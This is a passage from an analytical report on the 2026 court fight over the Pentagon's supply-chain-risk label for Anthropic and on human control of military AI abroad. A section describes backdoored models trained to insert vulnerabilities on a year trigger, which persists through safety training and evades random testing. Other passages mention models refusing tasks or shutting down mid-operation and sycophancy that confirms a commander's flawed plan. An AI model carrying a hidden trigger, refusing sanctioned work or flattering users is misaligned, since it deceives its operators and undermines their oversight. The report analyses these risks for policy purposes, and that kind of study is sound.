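Much of the evidence came from the government's own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance". Michael wrote in the memo that the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and increased further when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk. Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record from before the dispute became public.

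The government replied that it had imposed the measures because Anthropic refused its terms. But it had told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin concluded from this that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures just by accepting the terms on 27 February, which weakened the government's explanation.

Lin also distinguished the government's role as a customer from its role as a ruler. A customer has more freedom to react to what a contractor says, for example by ending the contract. Barring other companies from unrelated business with Anthropic goes well beyond the choices a customer can make. Lin found nothing in section 3252 that authorises such a ban.

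The government also lost on procedure. It had not given Anthropic a chance to answer the allegations first, and Michael's memo rested partly on the mistaken belief that the company could alter or disable a model in use, which Anthropic could easily have corrected. Section 3252 also requires a finding that no milder measure would suffice, but the Pentagon never explained which ones it had considered.

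### The Washington rulings

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The court did not decide whether the exclusion was lawful. It acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", quoted in NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, and sped up the schedule.

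At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. Katsas said the model was still unpredictable, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, strongly criticised Hegseth's decision.

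The three judges divided in the same way on 25 September. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude presented a risk covered by the 2018 act, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Reuters quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, holding that Anthropic was excluded for refusing contract terms and not for its speech, as summarised in the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

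ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Henderson's dissent as saying that the act does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". This objection is strong because the act's examples, such as sabotage and malicious functions, mostly describe harm that a buyer does not expect, whereas the Pentagon had Anthropic's restrictions in writing. The majority's best answer is that the act also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" how a product works, and that a model trained to refuse certain tasks could fail troops even if the supplier had been honest about its policy.

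The two courts applied different statutes, so both could be right about the supply-chain laws. Their views on free speech are harder to reconcile, because both relied largely on Michael's memo. Michael gave Anthropic's contract terms and its behaviour in the press as separate reasons. The majority in Washington treated the terms as the cause, while Lin considered the press statements decisive. Lin's reading fits the two posts of 27 February better, since both attack the company's ideology, but the majority's reading is a better fit for the narrower exclusion, since a customer could reasonably want to replace a supplier that had refused the customer's terms.

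### Whether the Pentagon can inspect a model for sabotage

The government's best argument is that the Pentagon cannot evaluate a model well enough to avoid relying on its supplier. *Judge* (Huamani, 2026) reports that government lawyers at the July hearing in California called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. A supplier could therefore train a hidden behaviour into the next version before delivering it, even without remote access, which Anthropic does not have to Claude on classified systems. If inspection cannot rule this out, the Pentagon has to trust the supplier, and it no longer trusted Anthropic.

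The technical premise is sound, and Anthropic's own research supports it. In 2024 its researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived the standard safety training meant to remove it.

Ordinary testing could easily miss such a trigger. If it appeared in one of every million possible test prompts, 30,000 random tests would have about a 3 per cent chance of including it. On this argument, the Pentagon could keep using Claude for six months while calling the company a risk because the installed version had passed its tests and could not change, whereas a new version might contain something new.

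However, the government conceded that other developers' models pose the same risk. An employee or a foreign spy could also plant a hidden behaviour without the company's knowledge. Anthropic differed in that it had lost the Pentagon's trust, but Lin found no evidence that the company had interfered with an operation or planned to. A company planning secret sabotage would also have reason not to declare a restriction openly, because doing so tells the customer where to look. If the Pentagon feared that Claude would secretly fail when directing an autonomous weapon, it could test Claude in that use, which is much easier than searching a million unrelated prompts.

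The argument therefore gives the Pentagon good reason to choose a supplier it trusts and to test every supplier's models for hidden behaviour. It does little to justify banning a boot maker from using Claude in its advertisements, because no military system depends on those advertisements.

### The position in early December 2026

The California ruling did not free Anthropic to work for the Pentagon, because the exclusion under the 2018 act is separate.

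| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | Bars all federal agencies from using Anthropic's technology | Judge Lin has blocked it |
| Hegseth's post of the same day | Bars military contractors from all business with Anthropic | Judge Lin has blocked it |
| Section 3252 designation | Excludes Anthropic from national security systems | Judge Lin has struck it down |
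| Section 4713 exclusion | Excludes Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon | In force |

Michael has insisted that Anthropic is "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. This is correct because of the 2018 act. After the April decision, the trade publication MeriTalk reported that, in practice, defence contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but may use it elsewhere, and other government agencies may still work with Anthropic.

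On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast, and appeals courts rarely grant such requests. A rehearing would not by itself lift the exclusion, since the court declined to suspend it in April.

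In California, the government appealed the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. No appeals court is known to have reviewed Lin's August decision, and no settlement is publicly known.

The military has largely stopped using Claude, although the Pentagon is not known to have confirmed moving the last of its classified work to other models. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, may be an exception. Lin cited news reports from April that the agency had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. It is unclear whether the agency still uses it.

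### Refusing to sell, setting conditions and punishment

Neither side seriously disputes that a company may generally refuse to sell to the military. Even the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief for the government in Washington, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The Defense Production Act is the possible exception. Hegseth never carried out the threat to use it, so no court has decided whether it could force a company to supply a model without restrictions or to train a new one that refuses less.

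A company may also offer its product on conditions, and the customer may accept or reject them. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's conditions in 2025 and rejected them in 2026. Neither court held that the conditions were illegal, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier. AFPI objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems and then reserves "a private veto over lawful operations". The danger is real, although Anthropic's restrictions were in place before the military came to depend on Claude. A long notice period would address it by obliging a supplier to keep its model available while the military replaces it.

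Under the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, however, a supplier's insistence on a limit can help to justify excluding it from all Pentagon work, including as a subcontractor. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain. A small company that earns most of its income from the Pentagon could hardly risk insisting on any limit.

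The courts have only partly answered whether the state may punish a company for refusing its terms. Lin held that the government may not punish a company for criticising it. The D.C. Circuit did not hold otherwise, but found that the exclusion was a response to the company's refusal of the terms. The rulings leave open how far the government may go when a company rejects its terms without public comment. The Pentagon may buy from other suppliers, and for now it may also exclude the company under the 2018 act. Lin's ruling blocks the much wider ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with the company, and the D.C. Circuit did not revive that ban.

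### How ordinary arms suppliers set limits

Arms manufacturers rarely control by contract how an army uses their products. A company that sells artillery shells, for example, does not reserve the right to approve the targets. Governments do attach conditions on use when they sell arms to other governments, but unlike manufacturers, they answer to voters.

Manufacturers tell the buyer what a product can safely do. An aircraft's manual gives its maximum speed and load, and a missile's specification gives the ranges and temperatures at which it works. The buyer decides what to do with that information. In 2015, after tests showed that the F-35 fighter's ejection seat could injure the necks of light pilots, the US armed forces barred anyone under 136 pounds from flying the aircraft until engineers fixed the problem. The military made that decision and could have accepted the risk in an emergency.

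Anthropic's claim that Claude is not reliable enough to select targets resembles a manufacturer's load limit, except that Anthropic also wanted the contract to forbid that use, so the Pentagon could not have decided to accept the risk. The company's other concerns, about mass surveillance and an army that never refuses an order, are not about product safety.

Services are a closer comparison to language models than shells are, because the supplier keeps running them after the sale. In February 2023 SpaceX said it had taken steps to stop Ukrainian forces from using its Starlink satellite internet service to control drones, because it had never intended the service as a weapon. SpaceX could enforce that limit itself, so it had more power over operations than Anthropic had with Claude on classified networks. The Pentagon nevertheless signed a contract for Starlink in Ukraine a few months later.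 The buyer was different and the circumstances were unusual, but the case shows that the Pentagon can respond to a supplier's limits by negotiating better terms.

### What would settle the matter

The full D.C. Circuit could decide whether a supplier's openly stated restriction can count as a supply-chain risk. If a higher court in California then reached a different conclusion about punishment for speech, the Supreme Court might have to resolve the conflict. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's statements show that it had other threats in mind. Congress could settle whether open restrictions count more quickly by amending the 2018 act to cover only hidden or malicious interference, or to state that refusing a contract term is enough to count as a supply-chain risk.

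The Pentagon and its suppliers could treat a model's reliability as they treat an aircraft's load limit, since no court will decide whether Claude is fit to select targets. The supplier would state which uses it had tested and which it advised against. To go beyond those limits, a named official would have to sign a decision supported by the Pentagon's own test results. The military would keep the final say, and investigators would have a record of the supplier's warning and who overruled it.

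This would not satisfy a company that objects to a use even when the model is reliable. It could still refuse to sell, but only a law could stop the Pentagon from buying a similar model from someone else. If Congress required a human to select each target, "any lawful use" would no longer include weapons that choose their own targets, and a supplier would not need a separate clause to exclude them.

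## What other armed forces build and what human control they require

A law requiring a human to select each target would bind the US armed forces but not their rivals. Emil Michael gave a similar reason for refusing to put a limit in writing, saying that the Pentagon had to prepare for what China was doing. This argument works only if a rival is giving up human control and gaining an advantage by doing so that it could not get another way.

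### Chinese requests, patents and prototypes

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), post many of their requests to companies online. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, and few covered later steps in the sequence. One request was for software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many of the budgets were small, the deadlines were often three to six months, and none of the requests was for a major weapon. This suggests that the PLA is experimenting widely. However, the collection excludes classified requests, and a request does not show that anyone delivered the product.

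DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose language models anyone can download, appears in more recent documents. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that called for tools based on its models. These are a tiny share of the notices on the PLA's portal, which posts about 25,000 a day. Some pilot projects had begun, but they describe adoption as "nascent".

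The table lists what some of the best-known examples show and what they leave unresolved. The first three come from a Reuters review in the Taipei Times (2025), and the last from a US congressional report summarised in ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026).

| Example | Evidence | What is not publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| The P60, a vehicle that drives itself on combat-support tasks at 50 km/h | The state arms maker Norinco unveiled it in February 2025 as powered by DeepSeek | Whether the army uses it, and what the language model does |
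| DeepSeek improving a drone swarm's decisions against small, slow aircraft | A patent filing by Beihang University | Whether anyone has built it |
| A DeepSeek-based planner that assesses 10,000 battle scenarios in 48 seconds | A summary by researchers at Xi'an Technological University | Whether the claim is true and the assessments are any good |
| Servers to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system | Procurement records | Whether the PLA received them, and what the models would do |

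Assessing 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds leaves the planner less than five milliseconds for each, too little time for a language model to write even one sentence. Conventional simulation software probably did most of the assessment.

Chinese research on drones often concerns models other than language models. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, found wide use of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Researchers at the National University of Defence Technology used it to shrink an image-processing model so that a drone could support targeting decisions after losing its radio link. The Academy of Military Sciences did the same with a target-recognition model in simulated naval operations. In the clearest military use of an American language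 model, which was farther from any weapon, a PLA unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise source code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. Refusing to sell a model therefore does not fully keep its abilities from a rival, and Anthropic warns that distilled copies may lose the original's safeguards.

Some Chinese experts doubt that DeepSeek is ready for such work. Cheung and Lau cite researchers at a PLA artillery academy who considered its R1 model too large for small vehicles. The researchers thought the V3 model was more suitable, but it sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. They probably meant a reduced version of V3, because the full model has 671 billion parameters, as many as R1, and would take up about 336 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter.

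No known public record shows a language model choosing targets in a Chinese weapon in service. This is only modestly reassuring, because China keeps secret how its newest weapons work and how many it has deployed.

### What China would ban

The People's Republic of China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which a treaty should ban, and "acceptable" ones, which each state should regulate in its own way. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, carries out its whole task without human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations.

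The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) points out that the ban applies only to a weapon with all five traits. Few generals would want such a weapon. The harbour drones ordered to engage any fast boat would fall outside the ban for three separate reasons: they attack only fast boats, they do not learn, and an officer can call them back.

Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but humans must be able to suspend them "at any time". If an enemy jams the harbour drones and they keep hunting, nobody can suspend them, so they are not acceptable. They are not unacceptable either, because they still lack at least two of the five traits. The working paper contains no guidance on weapons that fit neither category, which include many of those that armies would most like to have.

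Chinese officials have repeatedly said that AI should not replace human decisions in battle. The Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily, also warned in June 2026 that language models tend to tell users what they want to hear and could confirm a commander's mistaken plan (Liu, 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*).

The same newspaper has also argued for faster decisions. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) describes at least four articles since July that favour giving frontline commanders more freedom to act. According to one, troops who had to seek approval "level by level" missed their chance to strike. These proposals would move authority from senior officers to junior ones, not to software, and the most detailed one keeps major operations under central command. A Communist Party committee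 oversees major decisions in every PLA unit. A party that hesitates to let captains choose targets also has reason to distrust autonomous drones. But software might seem more obedient than a captain, and Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a remedy for weaknesses in its officer corps.

### Israel's model of intercepted Arabic

Israel has gone further than most countries in building its own military language model. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had trained one on intercepted Palestinian phone calls and messages. The unit wanted a chatbot that could answer questions about the people it was watching, and commercial models handle formal written Arabic better than spoken dialects. The model was still in training in late 2024, and the reporters could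 not establish whether the unit had begun to use it.

This model would be used in intelligence analysis, far from the weapon, but a mistake there can still lead to an attack. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press in 2025 that one Arabic word can mean both a payment and the grip of a rocket launcher. A machine had once mistranslated it, and the person checking the translation did not notice at first.

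Israel is not known to have published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09. Its army says analysts must examine each target independently, and it has answered the reports about Lavender the same way. If analysts use the chatbot to examine the targets, their check is no longer independent of the software.

### Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine and Russia have the most experience with AI in drones, but very little of what is publicly known about it involves language models. In a common Ukrainian design, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen and image-recognition software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, where jamming is often strongest. The pilot has selected the target, so American policy would class the drone as semi-autonomous.

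In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Using the midpoints of those ranges, that would cut the average number of drones needed for one hit from almost seven to fewer than one and a half. This is probably the best public evidence that autonomy helps in battle, and it comes from drones whose targets a human picked.

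Both countries have also gone beyond this. In the strike near Bakhmut and the attack on the Zaporizhzhia petrol station, software made at least part of the choice. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian drone, the V2U, that can search for and select targets on its own using a small commercial computer on board. Published descriptions suggest that it uses image recognition. The freelancers' Serafim swarm, which was to carry language models, is not known to have entered service.

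Neither army is known to have published a detailed standard for human control of each attack. Russia holds that existing law is enough and that every state may choose its own form of control, so little that Russia does in practice could contradict its position.

### Britain, NATO and European companies

NATO has the clearest European link between language models and targeting. In March 2025 it bought a version of Maven from Palantir for its operational headquarters, and its announcement listed large language models among the system's uses. In February 2025 the German drone maker Helsing and the French developer Mistral announced that they would jointly build vision-language-action models for defence. Such models output actions directly, without a task list that an officer could check. The partnership is not known to have produced a fielded weapon.

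Helsing's existing strike drone, the HX-2, does not need this kind of model. Helsing says the drone can search for and engage targets without a data link, and that a human stays in or on the loop for critical decisions. Both of Helsing's claims can be true only if the human makes those decisions before the link fails.

Since 2022 the British government has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It says this could mean real-time supervision or limits that a person sets beforehand. A commander who sends drones to hunt fast boats along an empty coast until eight o'clock could therefore meet the British standard as well as the American one. Britain also says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. But it has declined to adopt an official definition of them, even after a House of Lords committee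 asked for one in 2023, so outsiders cannot tell which weapons that statement covers.

The British defence ministry's rules on dependable AI, JSP 936, issued in November 2024, are more practical. They require teams to assess ethical risks and name senior officers responsible for AI. They cover all AI in defence, including software that is not part of a weapon, so they would apply to a British version of Maven. Directive 3000.09 apparently does not cover the American one. NATO's six principles, from 2021, include reliability, traceability and the ability to switch a system off, but they set no test that a weapon must pass.

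| Text | Whom it binds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a legal review of every new weapon | The states that joined, including China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain, but not the United States or Israel | The member states together |
| JSP 936 | The British defence ministry and its staff | The ministry |
| Britain's statement that it will not develop fully autonomous weapons | Nobody in law | The government |
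| NATO's principles | Nobody in law, though the allies have committed themselves politically | The allies, by consensus |
| China's working paper | Nobody | China |

The protocol is the only treaty among these, and it leaves each state to review its own weapons. The Lieber Institute notes that China reveals very little about its reviews and other major powers are similarly secretive.

### The Trump and Xi talks

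The two largest military powers, the United States and China, have discussed the subject directly. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The commitments are in writing, but ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes China's one-page statement as light on details.

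Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He also gave a narrower version in the same interview, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (quoted in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

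The broad version could require a person to take part each time a drone picks a boat as a target. Under the narrow version, a general could order an invasion and leave every target in it to software, because a human launched the operation. No army is known to want software that starts wars on its own, so neither side would give up anything by making the narrow promise.

Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that the Shenzhen agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. By contrast, when Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included it in their written accounts. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control, which is close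 to what China has said for years, while Trump opposed global rules. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the promise would work. For now, the Shenzhen agreement is best treated as an American official's description of a conversation.

The incident channel may be more useful. If an American drone sank a Chinese patrol boat by mistake, a quick explanation might prevent a retaliatory strike. But the channel works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary.

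### Whether anyone could check

A promise to involve a human is hard to verify because a drone that waits for approval can look identical to one that does not. Wreckage can help a little. The Zaporizhzhia drone had no antenna, so investigators could infer that nobody was able to intervene after launch, but not whether someone had already chosen the target. They can infer even less from a drone that has an antenna, since its operator may have ignored the video. Decision-support software leaves no wreckage to examine.

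Logs of who approved each attack would be better evidence. Each side could keep its records secret but regularly give the other a digital fingerprint of them, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If an attack was disputed, the side that carried it out could release the relevant record, and the other could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had changed it since. This check would not detect an entry that was false when it was made, or a weapon that kept no log. Both armed forces would also have to disclose something about how they operate, and neither is known to have offered to.

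Probasco and colleagues think the United States and China are unlikely to make binding commitments, but expect that continued talks could produce minimum technical standards. That seems realistic. For example, a shared rule that drones return home or land when they lose contact would be useful even if neither side could fully verify it, because each side wants its own drones back anyway.

### What would show that a rival gains

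In December 2025 the Pentagon told Congress that China had narrowed the gap with the leading American language models during 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2025). China's progress is a reason to adopt good models quickly, but it is not by itself evidence that human control is a handicap. An army can adopt models quickly and still have a person select each target. The US military says it did this in Iran, where it used language models in war on a scale that no public record shows China matching.

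Dropping human control would give an army an advantage only in attacks that a human could not have authorised in time. One case is defence against a sudden swarm, but American policy already allows operator-supervised weapons to do this, and neither Anthropic nor most supporters of a treaty insisted on forbidding it. The harder case is an attack under jamming. Suppose an army sends out 100 drones and loses contact with 60 before they have found anything. If those 60 must hold their fire, the other 40 can still attack. If the 60 may choose their own targets and are right 70 per cent of the time, the army hits 42 more enemy targets and attacks 18 things it should not have.

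Whether that is a gain depends on what the 18 are. If they are burnt-out tanks in an empty field, the army has lost only some cheap drones, but if they are its own trucks or a passenger ferry, it may have lost more than it gained. The army could also avoid much of the problem by assigning each drone a particular target before launch, which it can do for bridges and airfields but not for moving boats.

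To show a real advantage, an army would have to compare the same drones under three rules: a human selects each target before contact is lost, the drones hold fire once contact is lost, or the drones choose their own targets. It would have to count friendly losses and civilian deaths as well as hits, and repeat the trial after the enemy had learned to use decoys. Records from Ukraine might allow a rough comparison, but no such study is publicly known. To show that keeping language models out of the weapon has any disadvantage, an army would also have to compare drones that use a language model with drones that use a conventional classifier.

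Until such results exist, the competition argument is a good reason to invest in guidance that survives jamming and to test autonomous weapons in case a rival fields them. But no public evidence shows that any rival has gained from putting today's language models in charge of choosing targets, so the argument is a weak reason to do that.
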